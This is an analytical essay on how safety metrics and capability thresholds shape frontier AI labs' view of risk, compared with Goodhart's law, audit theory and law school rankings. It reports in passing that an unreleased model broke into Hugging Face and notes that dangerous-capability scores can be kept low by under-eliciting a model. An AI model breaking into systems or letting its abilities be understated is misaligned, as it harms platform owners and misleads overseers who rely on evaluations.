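# How quantified safety metrics reshape what frontier AI labs treat as risk

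## What numbers do frontier AI labs use to judge safety?

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before a lab releases a model, and often while it is still training one, its staff have to judge whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, or cause it unaided. They cannot observe this in advance, so they test the model and compare its scores with levels of ability that the company set beforehand. Outside organisations also publish grades of the companies.

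Scores make safety judgements easier to check and dispute, but they may also distort them. A company that judges safety by scores may watch closely for risks that tests can measure, such as a model's skill at breaking into computers, and pay less attention to those that tests capture poorly, such as a gradual loss of public trust. How far this happens depends first on what the numbers are and how heavily the company relies on them when making decisions.

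### From a named risk to a safeguard

Most of the large labs have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which severe risks the company watches for, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the nonprofit that first proposed such policies.

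A lab starts with a threat model, a plausible account of how an AI model could lead to catastrophe. The most common ones in METR's comparison concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. The lab then works out what a model would have to be able to do for this to happen, and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. Staff then run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm. Some are question sets, and others are trials that measure how much further novices get with the model's help than without it. Testers are supposed to draw out everything the model can do, because less thorough testing would understate the danger.

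If the results suggest that a model has crossed a threshold, the lab adds safeguards. It may tighten security around the model's weights (the learned parameters a thief would need to run a copy) or restrict the released product, for instance with filters that block dangerous answers. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks also contained conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. These commitments vary in strength and change over time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In the version in force from July 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and declines to commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

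In the summer of 2026, OpenAI applied its safety framework, which has two levels, High and Critical, to a model called Astra. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use in which the model acted on its own. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra did meet the threshold. Two days later it released the model with stronger protections, which its *Safety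 overview* (2026) describes. Crossing the top threshold changed the conditions under which OpenAI was willing to build and sell Astra but did not prevent its release.

### Benchmark scores, capability thresholds and scorecards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule. Developers use benchmarks to compare a new model with the last one, and their safety staff use the results as evidence of whether a model is near a threshold. ExploitBench, one of the tests OpenAI ran on Astra, measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra got a perfect score. Scores on public benchmarks can mislead because the model may have seen the test material in training. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) raises this caution in its account of the Astra tests.

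Capability thresholds tie a finding to an action. OpenAI's High level for biology, for example, covers a model that can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The main users are the lab's own decision-makers, who consult the threshold to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Regulators have begun to rely on thresholds too. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to defining risk tiers that "are measurable".

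In a scorecard of AI companies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI marked twelve safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, most of them borrowed from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. They were intended for regulators checking whether a framework meets the law, investors assessing exposure, firms that build products on someone else's model, and campaigners. Regulators have a practical interest because California can fine a company up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework. But the scores measure only the written framework. A company could ignore an excellent framework, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, or behave well despite having a thin one.

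### How numerical is a threshold?

Most capability thresholds are written descriptions rather than numbers, and people use test scores to help decide whether a model fits them. Microsoft defends this approach in its framework, writing that qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility" while the science is young. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of another scorecard, likewise describes Anthropic's thresholds as a "qualitative boundary".

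*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, compares its members' thresholds for biological weapons and finds that all of them depend on whether a model gives an attacker "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help. Because "significant" has no agreed definition, developers have to judge how much help is too much. One test is unlikely to settle the matter, so the Forum advises considering several kinds of evidence together, though it concedes that the right combination is unclear. Anthropic goes further in its 2026 policy, saying that it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

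Some thresholds contain numbers. METR singles out xAI and Magic as companies that rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement includes achieving a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic has a comparable threshold for automated research, which applies if the company observes or expects two years of normal progress in one year. If a normal year multiplied the effective scale of its training by 9, two years' progress would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. Someone still has to judge whether automation plausibly explains much of the speed-up.

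These are exceptions. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve companies at 10% or less on quantitative risk thresholds. Numbers are even rarer for safeguards, and no company had committed to a measurable standard such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, the tricks users try to get around a model's restrictions.

Only the law sets a threshold that is purely a number. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a rule that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites as a regulatory proxy. Anyone with the training records can apply it, but computing power is only an indirect measure of harm. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that such a limit can miss a small model with dangerous abilities and catch a large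 harmless one.

Safety engineers in older industries put numbers on the harm itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation rule that a failure preventing safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Engineers can estimate such odds because they have long operating records and understand the failures. AI companies have neither advantage. None of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues examined had stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity.

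Safety judgements can be more or less quantified. Training compute is the easiest number to measure but the least informative about danger. The probability of a given harm is the most informative, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. Labs mostly work between the two, using scores to inform a verbal judgement. This lets staff weigh things the tests did not cover, but it also lets them reach whatever verdict is convenient.

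### Proxies and construct validity

A proxy is something measured in place of the thing one cares about, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. ExploitBench may be a valid test of turning known flaws into attacks, but it is only a proxy for the ability in OpenAI's Critical threshold, which is about discovering unknown flaws and exploiting them in well-defended systems. The skills overlap, so a model that failed the benchmark would be unlikely to reach the Critical level. But a model could in principle score perfectly and still be poor at finding new flaws.

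Even a lab that knows exactly what its model can do does not know how much harm will result, because that also depends on who gets access, what attackers want and how well the targets defend themselves. Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk and often leave out these outside conditions. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that capability is an indirect proxy but prefers it because it considers capability easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to harm than computing power is.

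That defence is reasonable for harms that begin with a model doing something difficult, like designing a pathogen, but much weaker for harms that need no unusual ability. Ziosi and colleagues say that capability criteria are a poor fit for risks to fundamental rights, since a model's performance alone does not reveal them. A mediocre model that thousands of employers use to screen job applicants could discriminate on a large scale without coming near any threshold.

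### The narrowing claim

Reliance on numbers might narrow what labs treat as risk in three ways, any of which could happen without the others. Labs might list a harm as a risk only if it can be measured (selection). They might move effort from unmeasured harms to measured ones (displacement). People might also come to understand risk as whatever the measures capture (redefinition).

Selection is the easiest to check, because labs publish their lists and some of their reasons. It gains support if a company requires a risk to be measurable before listing it, as OpenAI does, or if severe harms stay off the list until somebody builds a test for them. Evidence against it would be labs tracking dangers they admit they cannot yet measure, or leaving out easily measured harms because they think them less severe. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had committed to a process for discovering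 new categories of risk, which fits the claim, although a company may do more in practice than it promises.

Other parts of a company may handle harms that its framework leaves out. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company moved persuasion out of the framework and now addresses it through other policies and investigations of misuse. Anthropic writes that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. If the teams doing this work have real staff and authority, a short list of tracked risks reflects a division of labour.

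Published policies offer little evidence on whether safety metrics displace work on harms that labs don't measure. Testing this would require comparing staffing, spending, computing time and senior managers' attention before and after a metric was introduced. If the team working on unmeasured harms shrank while the team working on measured harms grew, that would be evidence of displacement. Growth in both teams would be evidence against it, as would cases where a test drew attention to a problem that nobody had been looking for.

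Redefinition concerns how people think, so the signs are indirect. One would expect staff to treat "below the threshold" as meaning "safe", and not to count an accident outside the tested categories as a safety failure. Overruling a good score, or changing a test when events contradict it, is evidence against redefinition. OpenAI did something of this kind in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said its framework no longer fitted the systems it was building and that it would rewrite it. The announcement followed Astra's results and a separate incident in which another unreleased model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. People who had wholly confused risk with their own measures would have had no reason to rewrite the framework. But OpenAI acted only after a break-in and a possible Critical rating,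 so the example does not rule out a milder form of redefinition.

A lab might also maintain safety metrics for outsiders but make its real decisions without them, which organisational researchers call decoupling. Thresholds that move whenever a model approaches them would suggest decoupling, as would release dates that never shift. Astra is some evidence against complete decoupling, since OpenAI gave the evaluation results as a reason for pausing work. The evidence is not strong, because the pause was partial and the model was on sale within four weeks.

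Reverse causation is harder to rule out. Labs may have feared bioweapons and cyberattacks first, then built tests for them. The harms labs measure would then be almost exactly the harms that get attention, even if measurement caused none of that attention. Telling the two explanations apart requires cases where the measure changed but the underlying danger did not.

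## How can a measure change the organisation it measures?

A safety score is meant to inform a decision about a model, but it can also change what the people who use it compare, how they spend their time and what they think their job is. Sociologists, economists and accounting scholars have described several ways this happens, drawing on schools, hospitals, factories and central banks. Each would leave different evidence. If a lab works hardest on the harms it measures, that evidence can help show whether the measuring caused this or whether the lab chose to measure what it already feared.

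### Putting unlike things on one scale

*Commensuration as a Social Process*, by the sociologists Espeland and Stevens (1998), defines commensuration as "the comparison of different entities according to a common metric". It turns different qualities into amounts on one scale, as prices do for goods and exam marks do for essays. Espeland and Stevens treat commensuration as a form of power as well as a technique, and ask what is at stake when people call something incommensurable, meaning that it does not belong on the scale.

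The SaferAI scorecard combines 65 weighted criteria into one percentage. Two companies could both score 30%, one because it describes its threat models carefully and the other because it has strong independent oversight. Whoever chose the weights decided how much careful threat modelling makes up for weak oversight, but a reader who sees only the percentage will not know that anyone made that choice. A company that wants a better score can work on whichever criterion adds points with the least effort.

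Refusing to use a common scale also has drawbacks. A lab with one safety budget already trades biological risk against cyber risk whenever it assigns staff, and a common scale at least lets people debate that trade-off. The harms most likely to be neglected are those that nobody manages to put on the scale, because they add nothing to the total however serious they are.

Changing a scorecard's weights would be a good test of whether it influences the companies it grades. If companies then rearranged their safety work, while their models and the dangers stayed the same, the scorecard would be the likely cause. Meeting notes might offer a smaller sign, such as staff excusing a weakness in one area by pointing to a strength in another, when nobody had thought of the two as exchangeable before there was a total score.

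### Expectations that come true

Reactivity is the tendency of people and organisations to change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. In 2007, Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied rankings of American law schools, described one form of it as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people act on the expectation built into a measure and so make that expectation come true.

Suppose a scorecard gives one lab a B and another a C+ because of a trivial difference. Researchers who care about safety apply to the lab with the B, and cautious customers prefer it. Two years later, that lab has the better safety team, and the original grades look accurate. So even if a grade predicts later performance, it may not have been accurate when it was given.

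To detect this, researchers would compare labs that were nearly identical when graded but fell on opposite sides of a cut-off. If the labs diverged only after the grades were published, the grades probably contributed. If the better-graded lab was already improving faster, its grade may only have reflected that trend. With about a dozen companies to compare, the evidence would be weak either way.

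Reactivity can also make an accurate grade obsolete within a year, because a company embarrassed by a low mark may fix the problem.

### Taking a part for the whole

In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, Bevan and Hood (2006) argue that anyone who governs by targets assumes that performance on the measured part can adequately represent the rest. They call this synecdoche, the rhetorical term for taking a part to stand for a whole.

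How reasonable this is depends on the quality of the measures. Managers may have good measures for a small part of what matters, which Bevan and Hood, following earlier researchers, call "dials". For a larger part they have "tin openers", indicators that raise false alarms and miss real failures, and for the rest they have no usable data. Managers can use a tin opener to decide where to start an investigation, but not to determine what it would find. An automatically scored set of virology questions is probably a tin opener. A model that can answer exam questions may or may not be able to help someone at a laboratory bench, so a high score is a good reason to run a trial with novices, but staff who treat the score as a dial will skip the trial.

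Relying on a measure can go wrong even if nobody cheats and the measure is accurate about the part it covers. The problem shows when the organisation draws a conclusion broader than its evidence, or keeps the same verdict after staff learn something important about the part they had not measured.

Good results can conceal the problem. Bevan and Hood list four situations that a manager cannot tell apart if all they know is that an organisation reports meeting its targets:

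- The work is good throughout.
- The measured work is good, but the unmeasured work has become unacceptably bad.
- People have met the letter of the target in a way that defeats its purpose.
- People have missed the target and manipulated the data to hide it.

The manager needs information from outside the target system, such as a complaint, an accident or an inspection that staff did not prepare for, because more of the same numbers would not help.

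### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the 1970s, Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, noticed that statistical relationships useful for prediction were breaking down. In his own account, reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), he writes that some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and the sharp inflation of 1973–74, but he found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed worst for the quantities policymakers had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he suggested "Goodhart's Law", meant as a humorous, throwaway line, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once officials use it to control something.

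Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns regularities that are real but depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Suppose the amount of money in ordinary bank accounts has long moved with total spending, so a central bank limits the growth of those accounts to restrain spending. Banks respond by inventing a new kind of account that the limit doesn't cover, customers move their money into it, and spending carries on. The old relationship breaks down because the limit gave banks a reason to get around it.

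Open Risk Manual's *Goodhart's Law* gives the popular version, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made famous: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This version is too strong. Goodhart wrote that regularities *tend* to collapse, and some targets hold up because the easiest way to hit them is to do the work. For example, a working attack on a test computer is hard to fake. Faking inability is much easier, since testers can get a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation by not trying very hard. A lab that wants to release its model without extra safeguards has a motive to accept that score.

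The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a related conclusion while working on how to evaluate social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he warns that when people rely more heavily on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, they have more reason to corrupt the indicator, and it becomes more likely to "distort and corrupt" the activity it was supposed to track (quoted in the teaching handout *Campbells Law*).

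Campbell's second warning goes further than Goodhart's law because he expected damage to the activity itself, whereas a number can stop being informative without harming anyone. School tests show the difference. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. Her pupils' scores no longer showed what they knew. If teachers instead give up discussion and writing to drill pupils for the test, the pupils get a worse education even if they earn their scores honestly.

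The Greenville teacher was gaming the test by improving the reported number without improving what it stands for. Bevan and Hood also count letting performance slip where no target applies as gaming, and they describe two other forms that were common in Soviet industry. The first, which they call a ratchet effect, arose because planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a sensible factory director would beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%. The second is a threshold effect, in which a uniform target pushes weak performers to improve but gives those above the target a reason to slip back towards it. Trying to fix one of these problems tends to make the other worse. A minimum standard for AI safety frameworks could have a threshold effect if the more careful companies came to regard everything above the minimum as optional.

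A second measure that nobody is rewarded for improving can reveal these effects. If scores on the target rise while results on a similar private test stay flat, the target has become less informative, as Goodhart predicted. If an independent check shows that the underlying work is worse than before the target existed, Campbell's stronger warning applies.

### Audits for show and audits that change values

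Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, has spent decades studying what happens to organisations when outsiders require them to account for their performance. He contrasts two outcomes, decoupling and colonisation. In decoupling, a small compliance office produces the paperwork for outsiders, and everyone else works as before. In colonisation, the auditors' categories spread into daily work until they change what people there value.

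Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, describes how colonisation might happen. An organisation that expects an audit creates records and controls for the auditor to inspect. After producing these records repeatedly, staff come to treat them as the plain facts of performance, even if they know how much the records leave out. They may then keep similar records in areas where no one has asked for them. Power wanted to explain why auditing keeps spreading although so many academics and practitioners criticise it. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, presents this account as an answer, more than 20 years late, to criticisms of his original thesis.

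If a lab went the same way, its staff might at first run an evaluation to help them decide whether a new model was dangerous. After twenty releases, they might ask only whether the evaluation was complete. Risk could be redefined in this way without staff deceiving anyone, because by then "safe" would mean to them that the evaluation was complete.

Power argues that the result need not be bad, because accounting can give a value visibility and practical force that it would otherwise lack inside an organisation. In an example he takes from Anthony Hopwood, another accounting scholar, the cost of patient care was only an idea promoted by health economists until accounting let hospitals act on it. Similarly, a lab may sincerely care about biological misuse but still neglect it if the lab has no test for it and nobody in charge of it. A failed test gives safety staff specific evidence to cite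 as a release date approaches. Power concludes that the well-known harms of auditing are one side of a trade-off.

His account is a theoretical model built on earlier research, so it gives little evidence of how often either outcome occurs. Many organisations probably fall between the two. For instance, when British local authorities introduced managerial audits in their children's homes, the change was uneven and open to negotiation, and older patterns of professional autonomy persisted.

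Decoupling and colonisation would be easiest to tell apart after an outside requirement to use the metric ended. A lab that had used the metric for show would drop it and change few decisions, whereas staff at a lab whose values it had reshaped would keep using its terms in private meetings and deferring to its results. While the requirement was still in force, one could ask engineers outside the compliance team what the last evaluation found and whether it affected their work.

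### Measured and unmeasured work

All of these mechanisms can influence where people put their effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled this problem mathematically, with an employer and a worker who chooses how much effort to give each of several tasks. The employer sees only imperfect signals of that effort, and can pay a fixed wage plus a bonus based on those signals. The bonus therefore affects both how hard the worker works and how they divide their effort among the tasks.

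In the simplest version there are two tasks, and the worker cares only about the total effort, *t*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub>, and not about how it is divided. Let α<sub>1</sub> and α<sub>2</sub> be what an extra unit of effort on each task earns. An extra hour is equally tiring on either task, so the worker will spend it wherever it earns more. The worker will put effort into both only if

α<sub>1</sub> = α<sub>2</sub> = *C*′(*t*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub>),

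where *C*′ is the personal cost of one more unit of effort. If the employer has no way to measure the second task, α<sub>2</sub> must be zero. Any bonus for the first task, however small, then draws all the effort away from the second. An employer who needs both has to set α<sub>1</sub> to zero as well and pay a fixed wage, even if the first task is easy to measure accurately. The worker does not stop working, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point and will divide that amount of effort as the employer asks.

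Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts seldom contain incentives for finishing on time, although delays are common and miserable for the homeowner. A homeowner can measure lateness but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and a builder with a bonus for speed would neglect them. Commercial construction contracts often do contain such incentives because, they argue, commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality. They concede that another plausible explanation is that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would nullify a deadline.

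Holmstrom and Milgrom's result depends on the two tasks competing for the same effort. If work on one makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task can benefit both. For example, software that a lab builds to run its cyber evaluations might make it easier to try out a first test for a harm that nobody has measured. They also propose dividing the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. A lab could do this with separate teams. But if senior managers then fund whichever team has the more impressive numbers, the tasks will compete for the company's budget instead of for staff time.

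AI labs do not generally pay safety researchers according to test scores, so the model applies to them only if other rewards have the same effect as pay. Promotion, publicity and permission to release an AI system could all have that effect. Researchers who care strongly about an unmeasured harm may also keep working on it without any reward.

### A worked example

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how much can depend on where the effort comes from. A safety team has 10 staff-months to divide between a measured task, *a*, and an unmeasured task, *b*. The value of its work is

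6√*a* + 8√*b*.

Because of the square roots, the first month spent on a problem achieves more than the tenth. The unmeasured task has a multiplier of 8 rather than 6 because it is somewhat more valuable.

The team does best when one more month would add the same value to either task. This happens when 3/√*a* = 4/√*b*, so the team spends 3.6 months on *a* and 6.4 on *b*, for a total value of 31.6.

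Now the company introduces a metric for *a*, and the rewards attached to it make that task seem twice as valuable. The team acts as if the value of its work were 12√*a* + 8√*b*, so it spends 6.9 months on *a* and 3.1 on *b*. The true value falls by about 6%, to 29.8, but managers who look only at the value from *a* see it rise by 39%, from 11.4 to 15.8.

Suppose instead that the company gave safety only 5 staff-months before the metric existed. The team divided them sensibly, and its work had a value of 22.4. The metric makes the problem visible, and managers raise the total to 10 staff-months. The team still favours the measured task too much, but its work now has a value of 29.8, a third more than before.

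| | Months on *a* | Months on *b* | Value of *a* | Value of *b* | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months, no metric | 3.6 | 6.4 | 11.4 | 20.2 | 31.6 |
| 10 months, with metric | 6.9 | 3.1 | 15.8 | 14.0 | 29.8 |
| 5 months, no metric | 1.8 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 14.3 | 22.4 |

(Rounding accounts for small differences in the totals.)

The same distorted split is a loss for a company that was already spending 10 months on safety, but a large gain for one that was spending 5. The effect depends on whether the metric increases total effort or only redistributes it. In this example, the company spending 5 months needs to add only about 0.6 of a month to offset the distortion.

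When the total time doubles from 5 months to 10, the time spent on *b*, the unmeasured task, falls from 3.2 months to 3.1. The total would have to reach 10.4 months to bring *b* back to 3.2. A metric can therefore make a company safer overall without reducing the harms it leaves out.

In a real lab, it would also matter where any extra months came from. The lab would be doing more safety work if managers took them from product development. But if managers took them from another safety team whose work nobody was counting, the metric would only have moved effort between teams, and the company's reports would wrongly show an increase in safety work.

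## What did rankings do to American law schools?

U.S. News & World Report first ranked American law schools in 1987 and has ranked them every year since 1990. The rankings have a powerful influence on the schools, though the magazine has no legal authority over them. That influence depends entirely on the people who read the rankings, which makes them more like a scorecard of AI companies than a regulator's standard.

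U.S. News ranked every accredited law school on one scale and had no serious rival, so researchers could study how the whole field responded to a single ranking. In most other fields, rankings covered only the top 25 or 50 schools.

### How the ranking works

U.S. News combines several measures into one score, using weights it chooses. *Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006) describes the 2003 formula, and Above the Law's *End of an Era* (2026) gives the current one.

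| Component | 2003 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation among academics, lawyers and judges | 40% | 25% |
| Selectivity (test scores, grades, acceptance rate) | 25% | 10% |
| Graduates' jobs and success in the bar exam, which licenses lawyers | 20% | 58% |
| Faculty, library and other resources | 15% | 7% |

Under the older formula, entering students' median score on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) counted for 12.5% of a school's total score. But in a 1998 analysis cited by Sauder and Lancaster, Stephen Klein and Laura Hamilton found that median LSAT scores alone could explain 90% of the differences in rank. This is probably because schools with high-scoring students also tend to have strong reputations and good job figures.

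U.S. News rescales the totals so that the top school scores 100. If Yale leads with 22 points and the University of Alabama has 10.4, Alabama's score is 100 × 10.4/22, or 47.3. From 1993 to 2003, the magazine gave numbered ranks to the top 50 schools and sorted the other 130 or so into three lower tiers.

Sauder and Lancaster estimated every school's score for 2000 to 2003 and found that the scores formed a bell curve. A few schools stood well apart at the top, but most were crowded near the middle, where the magazine drew its lines between the upper tiers. A school with ten rivals within one point above it can rise ten places by gaining a point, while the same gain at the top might not change a school's rank at all. About 68% of the top 50 changed rank in a typical year, and Sauder and Lancaster attribute most of this movement to statistically insignificant changes in score.

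### What administrators said they changed

Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that law schools had moved money towards whatever the ranking counted, that staff had seen their jobs change, and that some schools were gaming the numbers. They began publishing their findings in 2004, and their work on self-fulfilling prophecies came from the same project. By the time of *Rankings and Diversity* (2009), they had carried out about 165 long interviews with law school administrators, faculty and staff, visited seven schools to ask people in different offices how the ranking affected their jobs, and spoken briefly to 93 prospective students.

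The clearest example of wasted money is advertising. In *Rating the Rankings*, a summary of the project for general readers in Contexts, Sauder and Espeland report that many schools spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on glossy brochures and mailed them only to staff at other law schools, who might fill in the magazine's reputation survey. Most administrators admitted they rarely read the brochures they received, and one dean threw them straight into the recycling. The spending may have achieved very little. Sauder and Lancaster describe an earlier study in which Richard Schmalbeck found that law schools' reputations were durable and that a fall in rank did not lower a school's reputation score the following year. Still, few deans were willing to stop advertising and risk dropping ten places.

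The change in scholarships mattered more to students. Schools shifted aid from applicants who needed it to applicants with high LSAT scores. Because the ranking used the median LSAT score, it mattered whether an applicant scored above or below the median, but not by how much. A small difference in scores could therefore decide who got a scholarship. In a safety team, a shift like this one in aid would count as displacement.

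Careers staff who used to counsel students and build contacts with employers now spent much of their time tracking down every graduate to record whether they had a job. Some felt a conflict of interest when a student received a poor offer shortly before the school's figures were due. The student might do better to wait, but the school needed to count another graduate as employed. Admissions staff faced a similar pressure. An experienced administrator, whom Espeland and Sauder call Jean, said that schools now turned away applicants whose records suggested they would do well. She also knew several people who had lost their jobs when their school's rank fell.

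Some schools went further and changed the numbers without changing much else. They temporarily moved admitted students with low test scores into part-time or night programmes, which kept those scores out of the figures for selectivity. Others encouraged or required professors to take leave in the spring, because the student-faculty ratio was calculated in the autumn. In 2002 Dale Whitman, then acting president of the Association of American Law Schools, listed more tactics in its newsletter. Schools encouraged applications from people they would reject, to look more selective, and gave temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates.

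These findings rest mainly on interviews, which are good evidence of how administrators reasoned and what happened in particular offices. Interviews are much weaker evidence of scale, and these do not establish how many schools hid students in part-time programmes or how much scholarship money was involved. Most interviewees also disliked the ranking, so they may have blamed it for decisions that competition for students would have forced on them anyway. But people in different jobs at many schools described the same pressures, and administrators had little to gain by admitting that their own profession gamed its statistics.

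Many interviewees also feared that chasing LSAT scores was making law schools less diverse. Espeland and Sauder report this concern but do not estimate the size of any effect. U.S. News had published a racial diversity index since 2001, but the index was flawed because it rated a school that enrolled mostly one minority group as less diverse than a school with a broader mix. Howard University, which admits a high proportion of African Americans, therefore did comparatively badly. U.S. News also left the index out of the overall rank, which Espeland and Sauder thought greatly weakened it. A harm can thus be measured publicly and still get little attention if the measure does not count toward the score people care about.

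### What a change of rank did to applications

Sauder and Lancaster tested the effect on admissions with statistics. They combined the magazine's rankings with official admissions data for 1996 to 2003 and compared each school with itself in different years. Lasting features such as a school's location or its long-standing prestige could not explain the results, because these stayed the same while the rank moved. For a school in the top 50, they estimated that rising one place led to:

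- about 19 more applications
- an increase of 0.13 percentage points in the share of applicants with LSAT scores of 160 or above
- an increase of 0.18 points in the share of admitted students who enrolled
- a fall of 0.2 points in the share of applicants the school admitted.

Moving one place in the rankings made little difference, but schools often moved several. Wisconsin fell from 23rd in the 1996 ranking to 43rd in 1997. Its applications then dropped from 1,915 to 1,536, a loss of nearly 20%, while the average top-tier school lost 9%. The number of applicants scoring above 160 on the LSAT fell from 614 to 444.

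The evidence is more mixed for lower-ranked schools. Top-tier schools received about 177 more applications than fourth-tier schools, but Sauder and Lancaster found no significant difference in applications among the second, third and fourth tiers. Rank also had little effect on tuition fees.

Comparing a school with itself over time does not rule out every other explanation, since a new dean or building might improve both its rank and its number of applicants. But Sauder and Lancaster argue that much of the movement in rank was statistical noise. If so, many schools rose or fell for reasons unrelated to their quality, which makes it more likely that the ranking itself affected where students applied.

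Administrators feared that a lower rank would drive away good students, which would lower the rank again. Sauder and Lancaster found such a loop, in which each extra percentage point of high-scoring applicants raised a school's later rank by about half a place. But their estimates imply that the loop was weak for most schools, and probably weaker than administrators feared. A school that rose ten places would gain 1.3 percentage points of high-scoring applicants, which would raise it only about two-thirds of a place further. Stake and Alexeev, in *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?*, also found what they call an "echo effect", in which the ranking published each spring influences the data the magazine collects for the next one.

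### Why schools could not keep the ranking at arm's length

In 2003, 178 of the 186 deans of accredited law schools signed a letter to prospective students objecting that the ranking failed to measure many of the things students said they cared about, including teaching quality. The natural response would have been decoupling, which means keeping up the figures for outsiders while ignoring the ranking in private.

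*The Discipline of Ranking*, a 2009 article by Sauder and Espeland in the *American Sociological Review*, tries to explain why this did not happen. Part of the explanation is that applicants, employers, alumni and trustees all read the same ranking and each dealt with a different part of the school, so the paperwork that can satisfy an inspector was not enough. One dean they interviewed said professors dismissed the ranking as nonsense until the school dropped. Then the trustees asked why they should provide more money, and alumni hesitated to support a school that seemed to be in decline. The ranking was also relative, so a school whose own figures had not changed could fall because its rivals had improved theirs.

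Rankings also affected the staff themselves. Sauder and Espeland draw on the philosopher Michel Foucault's argument that people under constant observation come to police their own behaviour. Administrators were anxious about falling and attracted by the prospect of rising. Even resisting the ranking drew them in, because they had to study the formula to attack it. One dean told the researchers that the school now did almost nothing without first considering the effect on its rank. By then the school's own managers were applying the pressure, and the magazine no longer had to. This is close to what Michael Power calls colonisation, and to the kind of redefinition that would matter most in an AI lab.

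Half a dozen prominent publications ranked business schools, so a random fall in one list mattered less than it did for law schools, and a business school could promote whichever list suited it best. Sauder and Espeland, who interviewed 30 business school administrators for comparison, conclude that law schools would benefit from more rankings, although they were uneasy about prescribing more numbers. But Kimberly Elsbach and Roderick Kramer found in 1996 that even small changes in rank could provoke an identity crisis at business schools. Still, the comparison suggests that a metric has more power over an organisation when outsiders have nothing else to consult.

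### The case for the rankings

Before the rankings, applicants choosing a law school relied on acquaintances, college advisers and a few guidebooks. U.S. News complained in 1990 that people could compare compact-disc players more easily than professional schools, and that some educators preferred it that way. A law degree is expensive and its quality is hard to judge from outside, so even a crude comparison had some value. One of the few deans who supported the ranking told Espeland and Sauder that deans could once "pontificate" about how great their programmes were, but that "with these numbers, you can't just talk."

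In 1998 the legal scholar Russell Korobkin argued that the accuracy of a ranking was relatively unimportant, because its real value was in helping the best students and the best employers find each other. If both groups go to the highest-ranked schools, they will meet there whether or not those schools teach well, so a self-fulfilling ranking still serves its purpose. This helps students who can get into a top school, but it offers much less to a school that falls in the rankings by chance or to a good candidate rejected over two points on a test.

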